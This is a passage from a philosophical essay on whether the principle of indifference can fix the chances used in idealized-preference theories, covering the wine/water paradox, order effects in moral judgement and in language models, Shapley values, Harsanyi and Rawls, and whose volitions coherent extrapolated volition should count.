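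The same paper objects to calling every log-uniform distribution a "Jeffreys prior". Jeffreys's general method starts from a statistical model, which gives the probability p(y | θ) of each possible observation y for each value of an unknown quantity θ. The Fisher information I(θ) is the average squared rate at which log p(y | θ) changes with θ, so it is high where a small change in θ greatly changes what we should expect to see. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to √I(θ). If we describe θ by another quantity φ, the Fisher information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, as the change-of-variable formula requires. Two people who use this method therefore reach the same distribution, even if one works with θ and the other with φ.

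This doesn't solve Rosa's problem, because a length of reflection doesn't come with a statistical model, and different models give different answers. If we could observe a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with mean T, Jeffreys's method would make log T uniform, and the chance that T exceeds 100 years would be 0.33. If we could instead count how often Rosa changes her mind, and the count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to T, the method would make √T uniform and the chance would be 0.71. According to Robert and colleagues, Jeffreys accepted that no rule can be invariant under every transformation without contradicting itself.

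### Wine and water

The logarithm reconciles quantities that are powers of one another, but it fails when they are also related by addition, as in a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. If the amount of water is uniformly distributed, the probability that at least 5 cc is water is 1/2. If the ratio of wine to water is uniform, the probability is 1/10, and if the ratio of water to wine is uniform, it is 9/10.

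Taking logarithms removes the conflict between the two ratios, since both now give 1/2. But taking the logarithm of water's share of the total gives about 0.27. Van Fraassen credits this result to Peter Milne and concludes that symmetry can prompt useful questions but can't supply probabilities by itself.

Rosa faces the same problem if time spent reflecting leaves less time for acting on the results. Suppose she has 1,001 years to divide between reflecting and acting, with at least a year for each. If the logarithm of her reflecting time is uniform, her chance of reflecting for more than 100 years is 0.33. If the logarithm of her acting time is uniform, the chance is 0.98. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two times is uniform, it is 0.66.

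Jeffrey Mikkelson, in *Dissolving the Wine/Water Paradox* (2004), proposed applying indifference to the amounts of liquid, because the amounts determine the ratios. The total is fixed, so each extra cc of wine means one less cc of water, and a uniform distribution over one amount is also uniform over the other. This gives an answer of 1/2. By the same reasoning, Rosa has a 0.90 chance of passing 100 years, whether we start from her reflecting time or her acting time. This approach improves on the logarithm, but it depends on the total being fixed. It also assumes that we should be indifferent over years of reflection, which is harder to defend than indifference over cubic centimetres of wine.

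*A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023) reaches a non-uniform distribution instead, by combining maximum entropy with Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers the leading digit is more often small than large. On their account, the principle of indifference has a whole family of solutions, and each needs its own justified boundary condition. Rosa would have to find such a condition for reflection.

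### Indifference about causes

Mikkelson's reason for preferring amounts to ratios resembles a more general proposal in Huemer's (2009) *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, that we should apply indifference to whichever quantity is more basic in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects in this order, for example, and parts before wholes. In one of Huemer's cases, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so each colour gets a probability of one third, and so does the lamp's being on. It would be odd to start by giving the lamp an even chance of being on and work backwards to the marble.

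Huemer also considers a driver, Sue, who has travelled 100 miles in between one and two hours. The probability that her trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if the distribution is uniform over durations, but 2/3 if it is uniform over speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3 because Sue's speed caused the trip to take as long as it did.

Reflection could work like Sue's trip. If Rosa has a fixed programme to get through, her speed explains how long she takes, so we should make the distribution uniform over speed, and her chance of passing 100 years is 0.009. But she might instead set a timer and stop when it rings. The number of years is then the more basic quantity, and the chance is 0.90. Or she might start with a deadline of one year and keep multiplying it until she is satisfied. The number of multiplications then explains the length, and because that number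 is a logarithm of the length, the chance is about one third. If a device sets the length by spinning a dial, the most basic quantity is whichever one its designer marked on the dial. Applying Huemer's proposal therefore requires a causal account of the reflection, which we have to make up if the reflection never takes place.

Even knowing the cause may not settle which quantity should get the uniform distribution. Sue's speed can also be described by her pace, the time she takes per mile, which lies between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes. Speed and pace describe the same fact about her driving, so neither causes the other, but a uniform distribution over pace gives 1/2 again. Huemer allows that some cases may be indeterminate because neither description is more basic, and this looks like one of them, although it is his own example. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*,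 says it isn't obvious how the proposal applies to the cube factory, and shows that even at the basic level, Huemer's argument about possible laws of nature depends on how one divides up the laws.

### Information and intelligence

Length of reflection has an agreed measure, since everyone can tell whether two stretches of time are equally long. Idealization theories also appeal to being better informed or more intelligent, which are harder to measure.

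Information is measured in bits. A message that had probability p before it arrived carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The number of bits depends on what the person already expected. "The hull is rotten" gives Rosa one bit if she thought it had a 50% chance of being true, and about 3.3 bits if she thought it had a 10% chance. So to measure how much an idealization would teach her, we need a probability distribution over what she might learn, but we were hoping to use the measurement to choose a distribution. Bits also don't measure relevance, since a telephone directory contains far more of them than a surveyor's report.

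Even a good unit wouldn't determine which scale the distribution should be uniform on. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and five bits are enough to pick out one of 32. Suppose Rosa will receive between one and ten bits. Her chance of getting more than five is 0.56 if the number of bits is uniformly distributed, but 0.97 if the number of possibilities is uniformly distributed.

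The problem is worse for intelligence, because IQ tests mainly rank people. Their designers convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because of this conversion. If we choose an IQ uniformly between 100 and 130, the chance of exceeding 115 is one half, but if we choose uniformly among the corresponding percentiles, it is about 0.28. Neither scale is much use for an idealized Rosa who is cleverer than anyone who has ever taken the test. All such people would have percentiles just below 100, and their IQ scores would be extrapolated from a population that doesn't include them.

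## A random order of arguments and experiences

Suppose we have chosen how long Rosa reflects and also fixed a list of books, conversations and voyages, each of which she goes through exactly once. She can still take them in different orders, which matters if her reflection is path dependent. Any single order looks arbitrary, so one might draw an order at random or average over all of them. The principle of indifference seems to suit this case better than it suits chords or years of reflection, because a list of ten items has exactly 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all with the same contents.

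### When the order of arguments matters

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) describes a simple way for order to matter. Someone considers connected propositions one at a time. He has an initial disposition towards each, which is the verdict he would give if he considered it alone. He follows it unless it conflicts with what he has already accepted, in which case he accepts what his earlier verdicts imply. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule.

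In List's example, a man finds each of these propositions plausible when he considers it alone:

- P: young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If P, then compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Q: national service reduces crime by young people.
- If Q, then national service is justifiable.
- R: national service is justifiable.

If he begins with P and its conditional, he has to reject R. When he later accepts Q, he has to reject the conditional that leads from Q to R. If he begins with Q and its conditional, he accepts R. When he later accepts the conditional about P, he has to reject P. He has the same dispositions in both cases and reasons validly throughout, but reaches opposite conclusions about national service.

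Drawing the order at random doesn't give the two conclusions equal chances. The five propositions have 120 orders. He rejects national service only in the 28 orders where he considers both P and its conditional before he reaches R and before he has considered both Q and its conditional. He therefore accepts national service with probability 92/120, or about 0.77. If the conclusion R is taken off the list and he infers it from the other four propositions, his chance of accepting national service falls to 1/2, even though the arguments are the same. This is because he overrules whichever of the four comes last, and that proposition is equally likely to belong to either side.

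List proves that two orders can lead to contradictory verdicts on a proposition only if the initial dispositions are inconsistent, as Rosa's are. If they are consistent but the person overlooks some of their implications, the order can affect whether he accepts a proposition, but no order will lead him to accept its negation. So if Rosa's dispositions were consistent and she already accepted everything that followed from them, she would reach the same verdicts in any order. List also mentions the opposite rule, under which people revise old verdicts to fit new ones. If Rosa followed that rule and kept going back over all five propositions, she might reach a view that didn't depend on where she started.

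Consistency protects groups less, which matters if several ideal selves are to vote. List describes a government of three ministers who agree that they can increase spending on all three of education, health and defence only if they raise taxes. Each minister wants to increase a different two of the three budgets, and none wants to raise taxes. Each has consistent views, and every spending increase has a two-thirds majority. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve two increases and have to refuse the third. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three increases and must raise taxes, which none of them wants.

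With a random agenda, the ministers overrule their own majority on whichever of the four items comes last, so there is a 1/4 chance of a tax rise that nobody wants. List shows that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem in general. If members may hold any consistent views, no rule that treats members equally and works the same way for every proposition can always deliver a complete set of verdicts that doesn't depend on the order. He also points out that whoever sets the order can steer the result. A random order takes away that power, but whoever chooses the items may still have plenty.

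### Living one life after another

Some experiences change the person who is judging, whereas arguments can leave her character much as it was. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that we cannot define a person's well-being by what she would prefer if she were fully informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which applies his objections to coherent extrapolated volition, traces part of his case to the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Rosa's advisor spends forty years alone at sea and then forty years in a large family. She may find the family noisier and more intrusive than she would have if she had lived with them first.

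Sobel considers amnesia as a remedy. The advisor lives each life in turn and forgets it before the next begins, so she comes to each one fresh. After the last life, all her memories return and she compares them. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. By then, the advisor has to judge the family years as someone who also remembers the sea. He adds that the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could go through it calmly might be too unlike Rosa to set the standard for Rosa's good.

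Sobel (2009) later defended idealization against a different attack in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, and gave an example in which varying the order is plainly sensible. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, Sobel suggests cleansing the palate between flavours and changing the order of presentation, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. Amnesia between lives is likewise meant to keep earlier experiences from affecting how later ones are judged.

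Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, points out a limit to the comparison. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give a person new tastes. Rosati argued that an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks that this difficulty is real, but that it doesn't show such an advisor is impossible.

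Averaging over orders can help when the advisor has a stable judgement that the order distorts. Suppose Rosa's advisor would rate the life at sea at 7 and the family life at 6, except that whichever life comes first gets two extra points. The ratings are 9 and 6 if the life at sea comes first, and 7 and 8 if the family life does. They average 8 and 7, which recovers the correct difference of one point. But if going to sea first turns the advisor into a person with different values, the average combines the verdicts of two different judges, and we need a reason to give them equal weight.

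A comment published with the article questions whether the advisor should live every life. Someone addicted to heroin would think that taking heroin is an excellent idea, but most people wouldn't want their idealization to treat that opinion as a reason to give them heroin. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because every order includes the experiences that corrupt the advisor's judgement.

### Do real judgements depend on order?

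Nobody has tried the amnesia procedure, but psychologists have tested whether the order in which people see moral cases changes how they judge them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it does, and that the effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups. This was surprising because philosophers know these cases well and are trained to handle them.

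Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, a follow-up designed to give expertise a better chance to make a difference. Each participant read two stories, in random order, about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts. One was Switch, in which the only way to save the five is to divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

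Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first, which is on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when it came second, which is slightly on the bad side. Ratings of the other two stories changed less, so the order affected whether people treated the two actions as morally equivalent.

| Pair of stories | Same rating for both, Switch first | Same rating for both, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
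| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the story, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but their order effects were no smaller. The effects were also not detectably smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share giving equal ratings was 26 percent when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 percent, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

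This is good evidence that verdicts on hard cases are unstable over a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about where long reflection would end, since a person's principles may be steadier than her reactions to stories. The results on whether order affects principles are mixed. In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which here holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of those who saw Push first, 46 percent endorsed it. In 2015 the figures were 59 percent with Switch first and 62 percent with Push first, so the effect did not reappear.

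The choice of stories did affect philosophers' views on another principle. Of those who had read Drop, 32 percent said that harming one person to help several was morally *better* when done in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. So even if Rosa heard her arguments in a random order, her principles could still depend on which examples someone had picked.

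It is also unclear how small the shuffled pieces would have to be. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, note that the order of the information within a single case could also affect how people weigh it. To remove that influence, one would have to randomize the order of the sentences within each case as well as the order of the cases, but most rearrangements of the sentences would make no sense.

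Language models show an even simpler sensitivity to order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenes, each of which violated a different moral principle, such as avoiding physical harm, loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six sets of scenes that differed in severity, and ran each set twice with the order of the scenes in each pair reversed. In 26 of the 30 comparisons between the two orders, one for each model and set, the reversal changed how the model ranked the principles or changed the way its choices failed to form a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with three of its six sets unaffected. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

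Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choice probabilities for each pair of principles over all six sets and both presentations. Four of the five models then had a tidy ranking, with physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Some of this comes from mixing mild and severe scenes rather than from mixing orders. The researchers also read each answer from the probabilities of the model's first word, without letting it reason beforehand, so models that think before answering may be more stable. Still, the result suggests that averaging Rosa's values over orders may produce a set of values that she wouldn't reach in any order.

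### More than one uniformly random order

Suppose Rosa decides to randomize anyway. If any item can come at any point, a uniformly random order is easy to define, because shuffling the whole list and drawing the next item at random at each step both give every order the same probability. The two methods can give different probabilities when some items have to come before others.

Let A be a sailing course, B an ocean voyage that Rosa can make only after the course, and C a month with her niece, which can come at any point. (These letters stand for experiences here, not for sets of values.) There are three possible orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. If Rosa draws a whole order at random from this list, each has probability 1/3.

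She could instead pick one item at a time, with equal probability among those available. The first item can be A or C, so each has probability 1/2. If she picks C, then A and B must follow in that order. If she picks A, she then picks B or C with equal probability. CAB therefore has probability 1/2, and ABC and ACB have 1/4 each.

Or she could draw from everything still on the list and do whatever is required before doing the item she draws. If her first draw is B, she takes the course, goes on the voyage and then visits her niece. This makes ABC the most likely order.

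| Method | ABC | ACB | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a whole order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Draw the next available item | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Draw any item and do its prerequisites first | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three methods give each option an equal chance at every draw, but the options differ from method to method. Rosa's chance of starting with her niece is 1/3 under the first and third methods and 1/2 under the second, which matters if the first experience shapes everything after it.

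The gap grows with longer chains of prerequisites. Suppose the sailing programme has ten stages in a fixed sequence, and the month with her niece can come at any point. If she draws one of the eleven possible whole orders at random, she has a 1/11 chance of seeing her niece first and the same chance of seeing her last. If she draws the next available item at each step, those chances are 1/2 and 1/1,024. With a long and complicated list, a designer may choose the stepwise method because it is easier to program than a fair draw among all the permitted orders, without noticing that it favours items with no prerequisites.

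### Splitting an argument

Even without prerequisites, the probabilities depend on what counts as one item. Suppose Rosa is so impressionable that the first argument she hears determines her choice. If there is one argument for buying the boat and one for helping her niece, a random order gives each side a chance of 1/2. Now suppose someone replaces the argument for helping her niece with three variants, which appeal to family duty, her niece's gratitude and the guilt Rosa would feel if she refused. Four arguments are now equally likely to come first, so the boat's chance falls to 1/4. With n variants on the other side, it is 1/(n + 1).

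The boat's chance is also 1/4 if Rosa always favours the last argument she hears instead of the first. The same thing happens when someone counts variants of whole procedures, but arguments are especially easy to multiply because a small change of emphasis makes a new one.

The method of drawing affects the chances here too. Suppose the three variants must come in sequence because each builds on the one before. There are then four possible whole orders, and the argument for the boat comes first in one of them, so if Rosa draws a whole order at random, its chance of coming first is still 1/4. If she instead draws the next available argument at each step, only the first variant competes with the argument for the boat at the start, and the chance returns to 1/2. So under the stepwise method, cutting an argument into successive stages doesn't change this chance, but adding variants that she can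 hear at any time does.

### Averaging over orders in game theory

There is a well-known precedent for averaging over all orders. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing what a group of people produce together. A cooperative game specifies, for every group S of players, the amount v(S) that the group could obtain on its own. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time. Each receives the amount by which their arrival increases what the people in the room can obtain, and a player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival. For player i in a game with n players, it is

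φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the groups S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the players in S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

In the glove game, L has a left glove, and R₁ and R₂ each have a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. L completes a pair unless L arrives first, so L's value is 2/3. R₁ completes a pair only if L arrives first and R₁ second, which happens in one of the six orders. The same is true of R₂, so they get 1/6 each. But if R₁ and R₂ act as a single player, there are only two orders, and L completes the pair in one of them, so L gets 1/2.

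This is another case of splitting, but here the number of players reflects who can make separate deals. When the right-glove holders merge, they stop competing with each other to sell to L, so it is reasonable for L to get less. Rosa's variants don't have separate interests, and it is hard to see what would make them three arguments rather than one.

Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to what all the players obtain together. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games. The symmetry axiom requires two players to get equal shares if they would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them.

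In the glove game, symmetry gives R₁ and R₂ equal shares but doesn't determine how those shares compare with L's. For that we need the rule about adding games. We can build the glove game by taking a game worth 1 to any group that includes L and R₁, adding a similar game for L and R₂, and subtracting a game worth 1 only to all three together. In each of these simpler games, the needed players are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. L therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each right-glove holder gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

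These conditions give Shapley a reason to weight all orders equally, beyond having no reason to favour any of them. Rosa can't use this reason directly, because the order of her arguments and experiences may change the final result. The glove holders end up with one pair worth 1 whatever order they arrive in, and the order affects only who gets the credit. Rosa has no such fixed total to divide, so the condition that the shares add up to the total doesn't apply.

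In 1988 Robert Weber described which rules remain if we drop symmetry. He kept Shapley's other conditions and added that nobody's share may be negative in a game where extra players never reduce what a group can obtain. The rules that satisfy these conditions are the random-order values, which average each player's contributions using a probability distribution over orders. The conditions allow any distribution, not only the one that gives every order equal weight. In the glove game, L gets 1 minus the probability that L arrives first, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

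Even a precedence constraint may not determine which distribution over orders to use. If R₁ has to arrive before R₂, the permitted orders have the same structure as those of Rosa's three experiences, with L in the place of the month with her niece. L gets 2/3 if we draw a whole order at random, but only 1/2 if we randomly draw the next available player at each step.

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a different value for games in which some players have already formed groups. It averages only over orders in which members of a group arrive one after another. To generate such an order, we put the groups in a random order and then do the same with the players within each group. Owen kept symmetry between players in the same group and between groups, but someone still has to specify the groups.

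| Groups | L | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| R₁ with R₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| L with R₁ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, R₂ gets nothing, even though its glove is just like R₁'s. R₂ always arrives either first, when there is nothing to pair with, or last, when the other two already have a pair.

Owen's two-stage shuffle helps with Rosa's arguments. If she puts the three variants in one group and the argument for the boat in another, each group has a 1/2 chance of coming first, and adding a fourth variant to the group of three doesn't change those chances. But she has to decide which arguments belong together. Her niece might say that duty and gratitude are both about family, while guilt is about Rosa herself. There would then be three groups, and the argument for the boat would have a 1/3 chance of coming first.

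## Random advisors: which population, and with what chances

If Rosa shuffles her arguments, she still judges them herself. She could instead let an advisor chosen by lot decide, so that nobody can accuse her of picking the answer she wanted. People are easier to count than arguments, since changing the emphasis can turn one argument into several. But Rosa still has to choose which population to draw from and whether to give equal chances to people or to groups of people.

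Suppose her village has 100 adults, each following one of three traditions. Ninety put family first and would tell her to pay for her niece's training. Nine value adventure and would tell her to buy the boat. One is an ascetic and would tell her to give the money to strangers.

| Tradition | Members | Its chance if people have equal chances | Its chance if traditions have equal chances | Each member's chance in the second case |
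|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 90 | 0.90 | 1/3 | 1/270 |
| Adventure | 9 | 0.09 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| Ascetic | 1 | 0.01 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the traditions have equal chances, the ascetic is 90 times as likely to become Rosa's advisor as any one of her family-first neighbours. Rosa could also compromise by making each tradition's chance proportional to the square root of its membership, which gives chances of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

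If each tradition gets an equal chance, the chances depend on where one tradition ends and another begins. For example, if the family-first villagers split into two churches, their combined chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Giving each person an equal chance avoids this problem but makes the chances depend on the size of each group. If 100 more family-first people move to the village, the ascetic's chance falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, even though nobody has any new ideas about how to live.

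If Rosa's question had a right answer that the villagers were trying to detect, she could weigh each tradition by the evidence it provides. Ninety people who learned their values from the same few grandparents provide less evidence than ninety people who formed their values independently, which is a reason to give the family tradition less than 0.90. A subjectivist can't use this argument, because on that view the villagers aren't detecting anything.

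### The reference class problem

The choice of the village was arbitrary too. Rosa also belongs to a country, a profession and a sailing club, and perhaps 60 percent of the club would tell her to buy the boat. This is a version of the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that the problem arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Suppose an insurer wants the chance that a particular man of fifty will live to eighty. If he smokes and runs marathons, the figures for men of fifty, for smokers and for marathon runners will all differ, and a class that matches him in every respect contains only him.

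Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who identify probability with relative frequency in a class. Hájek argues that the other interpretations have versions of it too. Laplace's classical interpretation requires someone to choose a set of equally possible cases. On the logical interpretation, a probability depends on which evidence we include. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce an outcome, but any actual set-up belongs to many types. Subjectivists who want our beliefs to match known frequencies have to specify which frequencies they mean.

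Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, such as a subjectivism that permits any coherent degrees of belief. Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories, because they don't explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. So he claims that the problem affects every interpretation informative enough to be useful.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. The probability of the advice to buy the boat is 0.09 given a random villager and 0.60 given a random club member, and these no longer conflict. He concedes that this doesn't tell us which conditional probability to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* defends using statistical tools to reduce the problem when we make predictions about many individuals at once, but grants that these tools cannot solve it for a single individual, and Rosa draws only one advisor.

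Rosa has one advantage over the insurer, who can pick a class that predicts badly. If she draws fairly from the village, the chance of an adventurous advisor is 0.09, because her choice of class sets that chance. But for the same reason, no later evidence can show that she should have drawn from the club.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The longest debate about assigning equal chances of being each person began with the economist John Harsanyi. In papers from 1953 and 1955, he argued that people's preferences between societies are impartial, and so moral rather than self-interested, when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in those societies.

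Suppose society x has n members, and let uⱼ(x) be the value to the observer of living in x as person j. The observer takes on j's tastes as well as j's circumstances, so if j hates sailing, a life at sea counts as bad. The derivation has three steps.

1. The observer obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so she values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
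2. Her chance of being each person is 1/n, so the value of society x is W(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]/n.
3. She accepts each person's own preferences about that person's life, so uⱼ is j's own utility function, and W(x) is the average utility in society x.

The third step requires a common scale for people's utilities. If we multiply all of Tom's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but Tom now has ten times as much influence on the average. So unless we can compare people's utilities, giving everyone equal chances doesn't give them equal influence. Harsanyi thought that empathy and our knowledge of psychology allow us to make these comparisons, at least roughly.

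Suppose that in one society of ten people, everyone has a utility of 5, and in a second society of ten, nine people have 8 and one has 0. The averages are 5 and 7.2, so Harsanyi's observer chooses the second. But her choice depends on the probabilities. If her chance of being the person with 0 is p, the second society has an expected utility of 8(1 − p), which is more than 5 only if p is below 3/8.

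The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Rawls denied that they should assign equal probabilities to the places. They have no evidence about how likely each place is, and he thought the principle of indifference was too weak a basis for a decision that they can't reverse and will have to justify to their descendants. He argued that they should instead roughly follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, here the first society. He thought such caution was also justified because they may care little about gains above a decent minimum and because some of the alternatives could be intolerable.

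Rawls also objected to having Harsanyi's observer adopt each person's tastes in turn. When Rosa gambles on a voyage, she judges every outcome by her own aims, but the observer judges one outcome by Tom's aims and another by the niece's. Rawls therefore doubted that the average represents what any single person wants. This objection would remain even if everyone accepted the equal chances.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin has absurd implications. Someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York would have to turn down a good one in Chicago because the flight there might crash. Rawls had limited maximin to choices about a society's basic institutions, so everyday examples don't refute his position. But Harsanyi also argued more generally that a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Suppose the second society gave nine people 1,000 and one person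 4.9. Maximin still selects the society where everyone has 5, but an expected-utility maximizer would agree only if she were about 99.99 percent sure of being the unlucky one. Rawls could answer that the people behind the veil aren't acting on probabilities, but he would still have to explain why they should give up so much to avoid a loss of 0.1.

Harsanyi also defended equal chances without relying on the principle of indifference. He argued that equal chances can express the moral view that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. They are then neutral in the sense of being fair, whatever evidence the observer has. This view also gives Harsanyi a reason to count people rather than traditions, since a tradition has no welfare apart from that of its members. I find this the stronger defence, but it supports equal chances only for someone who already accepts that moral view.

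All these chances belong to a single idealization procedure. Harsanyi's observer imagines being each person, and the result is one ranking of societies, by average utility. Nobody draws a lot, and no individual decides for the rest the way Rosa's advisor does. Choosing at random between Harsanyi's procedure and Rawls's would require a second distribution, which the equal chances within Harsanyi's procedure don't supply.

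### Who is in the class

Harsanyi's formula divides by n, so using it requires specifying who the n individuals are. This is easy when every option contains the same people, but many large decisions affect how many people will exist. Suppose one policy leads to 10 people with a utility of 8 each, and another leads to 100 people with a utility of 5 each. An observer who is certain to be one of the people who exist prefers the first policy, because its expected utility is 8 rather than 5.

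Now suppose there are 1,000 possible people, the observer has an equal chance of being any of them, and never existing has a utility of 0. The first policy has an expected utility of 80/1,000, or 0.08, and the second has 500/1,000, or 0.5, so she prefers the second. Adding possible people turns average utilitarianism into total utilitarianism, although the chances are equal in both cases. It is hard to make sense of a chance of being someone who never exists, and setting the value of non-existence at 0 is a further assumption. If there are infinitely many possible people, there may be no equal distribution over them.

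Animals raise the same question. Suppose there are ten people and ninety hens, and their welfare can be compared. With cages, each person has a utility of 8 and each hen −2. Without cages, eggs cost more, and each person has 7 and each hen 2. Cages give the higher average if we count only people (8 against 7), but the lower one if we also count hens (−1 against 2.5). The observer can't decide who belongs in the class by imagining herself as a random member of it, because she must know who belongs before she can do that.

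### Whose volitions an AI should extrapolate

This question is a practical one for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from all humans now living.

One of his reasons is that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Another is that a narrower class would give everyone outside it a motive to fight over the project. He tests this by imagining that terrorists are building the AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Advising them to adopt his values would be useless, but they might accept the general advice to include the whole world, so he thinks he should follow that advice himself. He adds that the starting class doesn't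 have to be permanent, since the extrapolated majority could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

Including everyone doesn't give everyone equal influence. In Yudkowsky's account, a strong and settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent. But he strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom, because somebody would have to define wisdom first. In his view, programmers who wrote their own definition into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy.

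If the first extrapolation turns out badly, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at a definition in total. He equates this to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because log₂ 3 is about 1.6. Trying sixteen definitions would be far more suspect. But the number of bits depends only on how many options the programmers choose among, not on how much the options differ. If one definition leads to F and another to A, a single bit is enough to decide which values prevail.

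Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the starting class. If animals deserve a say, the extrapolated humans will realize this and give them one. The extrapolated wishes of animals might be very strange. Living humans are also an obvious group for people to agree on, since they are the ones who can support or oppose the project.

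As Arbital acknowledges, the first two reasons would equally justify starting with the programmers alone. If the programmers ought to include everyone else, their own extrapolated wishes should lead them to do so, and other people's wishes might be strange too. The case for including everyone therefore rests mainly on the third reason, which concerns political agreement rather than moral standing. That reason doesn't explain why infants and uncontacted tribes are included, since they can't oppose anything. The account includes them for reasons such as decency, the feelings of relatives and the simplicity of the boundary.

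A comment published with the account disputes that it is obvious whom to include. One could also give equal weight to every human who has ever lived, include future generations, or weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal weights may not remove the motive to fight, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

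Even when the class of advisors is agreed, giving them equal chances can be dangerous if the draw decides who rules. One way to combine many people's wishes is to let them bargain and, if the bargaining fails, to choose a dictator at random, with equal chances for everyone. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100 to everybody else. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The malicious 1 percent could therefore demand all the world's resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the others would be better off agreeing. Rosa takes a milder version of this risk when she promises to obey whichever villager she draws.

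### How organizers draw citizens' assemblies

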